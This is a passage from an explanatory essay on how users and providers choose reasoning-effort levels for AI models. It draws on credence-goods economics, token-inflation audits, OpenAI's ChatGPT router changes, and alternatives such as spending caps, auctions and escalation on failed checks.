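| A company labelling product reviews overnight | $0.10 | $0 | $0 | −$0.06 |
| Someone waiting for an answer they can easily check | $2 | $0 | $0.75 | −$0.43 |
| The same person, doing other work meanwhile | $2 | $0 | $0 | $0.32 |
| Someone waiting who will act on the answer unchecked | $2 | $50 | $0.75 | $9.57 |

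Any single default is wrong for some of these users. Suppose that of 100 users, 99 are waiting for an answer they can check and one will act on the answer without checking it. A low default costs the group $9.57 in total, while a high default costs it about $43. A provider that wanted the best average result would choose the low default, which would give the less reliable answer to the person with the most at stake, so that person needs some way to ask for more work.

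### Why a good result doesn't show that the work was needed

To choose well, a user needs to know both what an answer is worth and how much high effort would raise the accuracy on that question. The user also has to choose before seeing any answer. In the experiments by Sun, Kwon and colleagues described above, models that read the task description chose effort levels no better than chance, and most users probably can't do much better.

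Experience may not help either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that people can judge clothes before they buy them and wine once they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973) added a harder case in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, the *credence good*, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) give the example, in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, of a car that needs only an adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs again and the owner notices no difference.

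Effort settings have the same structure. The table ignores the element of chance in each answer.

| | Low effort would have been enough | Only high effort is enough |
|---|---|---|
| User chose low | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| User chose high | Right answer, but the user paid too much | Right answer |

Someone who always chooses high effort gets right answers whether or not the question needed it, so they never find out how often low effort would have been enough. Someone who chooses low can learn this, but only if they notice when an answer is wrong.

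Dulleck and Kerschbamer use the term *overtreatment* for buying more than one needs, which seems to be common in other markets. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a US survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

Unlike a patient, a user can try the cheaper option afterwards by sending the same question again at low effort. Anthropic recommends that developers test the levels on their own tasks, which it calls an "effort sweep". For a company with thousands of similar requests, a sweep costs little and largely solves the problem. Retrying helps much less with a single question, because one success at low effort may be luck and the user has already paid for the high-effort answer.

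Results from such a test also go out of date when models change. Anthropic lowered the default effort on Claude Opus 5.5 and recalibrated the levels on Sonnet 5.5. For coding, it advises starting at xhigh on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but at high on Opus 5. It rates Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. OpenAI advises developers who move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their current level and the one below it. People who keep their old setting may pay for work that the newer model doesn't need.

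### What the seller gains from extra work

A seller that adds a fixed percentage to its costs earns more from a bigger job. If the prices in the example are 25% above cost, the provider makes 0.4 cents on the two-cent answer and 2 cents on the ten-cent one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that, under certain conditions, sellers have no reason to recommend the wrong treatment if every treatment earns them the same profit. One condition is that customers can verify which treatment they received. A flat fee per answer, with tokens sold at cost, would equalise the profit.

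A monthly subscription reverses the incentive. The fee is the same however long the model works, so the provider saves money when the model works less. Subscribers therefore risk getting too little effort, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call *undertreatment*.

Competition between providers doesn't necessarily prevent overtreatment. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers and a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The better provider can offer 70% accuracy for 31 cents or 90% for $1.25. After paying, the user is $1.09 better off with the first option, 55 cents better off with the second, and only 38 cents better off with the rival's best offer. The better provider can therefore supply the expensive version, keep the customer and make four times the profit.

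They also simulated a market in which nine small models competed to answer school mathematics questions using best-of-N. The providers settled on 16 samples per question, whereas an auction designed to maximise the total benefit to users and providers led to two samples. The total benefit in the ordinary market was 16% below what the same providers could have achieved. In a similar market with three reasoning models, where more compute meant longer reasoning, the loss was about 0.6%.

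The profit margins and the value of accuracy in these simulations are assumptions, so the size of the loss in real markets is unknown. Because the providers in the model choose the amount of compute, the result is also partly an argument for user control. A user who knew the accuracy and price of both versions would have chosen the 31-cent answer.

### Bills for hidden reasoning

If customers can't see what work a seller did, the seller can skip the unnecessary work, do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call *overcharging*. A mechanic who hands over the replaced part makes overcharging harder, but providers that charge for reasoning tokens and show users at most a summary of them offer no comparable proof. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) classifies commercial language models as credence goods for this reason, and argues for prices that remove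 the incentive to cheat.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term *token inflation* for adding hidden tokens to a bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could report tokens that the model never wrote or pad the reasoning with irrelevant text. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so even a small percentage of inflation could matter.

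CoIn is a proposed audit by a third party that doesn't reveal the full reasoning:

1. The provider converts each reasoning token, and the block of text around it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It combines these lists into a single cryptographic code and gives the code to the auditor. Changing any of the lists later would change the code.
3. If a user questions the bill, the auditor asks for a random selection of the lists and confirms that they match the code.
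4. A small trained model then estimates whether the selected tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

In tests with several kinds of padding, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake.

The audit in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) uses only the question and the answer to estimate how many reasoning tokens the model should have used, and flags bills that differ too much from the estimate. The same question can take very different amounts of reasoning, so the audit has to tolerate large differences.

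Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, showed that a dishonest provider could pass both audits and a third, because all three rely on evidence the provider supplies. The researchers recommend evidence the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, cryptographic proofs, or a third party that repeats the computation. These studies show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any company has inflated its bills.

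An accurate token count would prevent overcharging but not overtreatment, because it doesn't show whether the work was necessary. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) showed that the same is true of repeated sampling: users can't be sure the extra samples were needed, even if the provider discloses every sample and its stopping rule.

### Letting software choose

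Some of the choice is already automatic within each effort level. At lower levels, Claude can skip reasoning on simple problems, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at inferring from context how much work the user wants. A *router* also chooses which model answers.

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each query either to a reasoning model or to a faster, less capable one, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Many users were unhappy, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. The founder of one AI company told Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." A subscriber who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the router misjudged the question, the provider wanted to save money, or the better model would also have failed.

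Within days, OpenAI fixed a routing fault, raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o, the earlier model that many users missed. It also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that "most users will want Auto".

In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI said the move would give these users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The change may also have saved money, since Instant was the cheapest model in the series.

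In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu for subscribers to the higher plans. It left the feature on for people whose last chat had used it, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In June, the main menu changed to effort levels such as Medium, High and Extra High. In September, OpenAI (2026) extended the choice of model and effort to voice conversations.

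In less than a year, OpenAI moved from a router that chose the effort level automatically to a menu of levels for users. Cost, speed and users' attachment to GPT-4o may all have influenced that decision, so it doesn't show that the router chose badly. A fair test would compare the router's choices with users' own on the same questions, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one.

### How many people change the default?

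The best available figures come from Altman. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% after the router's launch, and the share among Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Plus subscribers could already select a reasoning model themselves, but few did until the router began selecting one for them.

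Besides adding the router, OpenAI released a new model and raised usage limits. The figures don't show whether the extra reasoning improved the answers. Many people ask ChatGPT questions that need little reasoning, so keeping a fast default may often have been sensible.

OpenAI removed a level called Thinking-Light in June 2026, and TheWinCentral reports that under 1% of paying subscribers had used it. Neither this figure nor the previous one shows how many people change a five-level effort setting, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published that number. If it is as low as these figures suggest, the provider in effect chooses the effort level for most people when it sets the default.

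### Other ways to divide the decision

**A default that users can override.** The Claude app marks a recommended level for each model and lets users change it at any point in a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the defaults work well for everyday tasks. This spares most people a choice they can't make well and still lets the nurse choose a higher level. It doesn't help people who never open the menu, and the seller still chooses the default. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator can set the starting level or remove some levels, so an employer that knows its staff's work can make part of that decision.

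A spending cap limits the loss from both overtreatment and overcharging, and users can set one without knowing how hard a question is. It doesn't help people who use too little effort, and a hard cap can cut the model off before it answers. Anthropic offers a softer version for agents, called a task budget, which gives the model an advisory number of tokens for the whole job so it can plan its work to fit.

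Providers could publish typical token counts for common tasks at each effort level, much as chambers of commerce publish standard times for common jobs in many repair trades. Users could then estimate the price before a run and more easily spot unusually large bills. But they can't judge from the price alone whether the extra work is worth buying.

The auction proposed by Artola Velasco and colleagues adds the missing information. Providers see a sample of the user's questions, then bid a price and an expected accuracy. The bid that offers the user the most value for money wins, and the payment depends on the second-best bid. Each provider then does best by using the amount of compute that gives the greatest total benefit. In the simulated best-of-N market, the auction raised the benefit to users by 29%.

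Users don't always gain from the auction, however. In the example with two providers, the winner would supply the 70% version, but the user would pay 90 cents for it because the rival is so weak. The user would end up 50 cents better off, slightly less than in the ordinary market. The auction also requires a reliable way to measure quality, and providers could collude.

Escalating to higher effort only after an answer fails a check means that nobody has to guess in advance how hard a question is. The failed attempt is also some evidence that the extra work was needed, which a single high-effort answer never provides. But escalation works well only if the check is reliable.

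Who runs the check also matters, because a provider paid by the token gains if the check rejects too many answers, and a provider paid by subscription gains if it accepts too many. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a similar conflict in medicine, where separating doctors from pharmacies removes the doctor's profit from prescribing more drugs. Users could likewise separate the check from the provider by running their own tests or using another company's verifier.

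**A stated value or deadline.** Users could state what an answer is worth or when they need it, and let software choose the effort level. For example, someone might enter $2 as the value of a right answer, $50 as the cost of a wrong one, and two minutes as the time limit. The software would put these figures into the formula above, with the measured accuracy and price of each level. The user's instructions would keep their meaning when a new model changed what "medium" does. Rough figures would often be good enough, since the best number of samples on a given question changes slowly with the value of the answer.

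This design still needs accuracy measurements for similar questions, which may not exist for unusual questions. It also reveals how much the user is willing to pay, so a provider that chose the effort level itself could keep adding compute until the user was barely better off, much as the better provider does in the two-provider example. The user could avoid this by keeping the figures in a program on their own computer and sending the provider only the resulting effort level.
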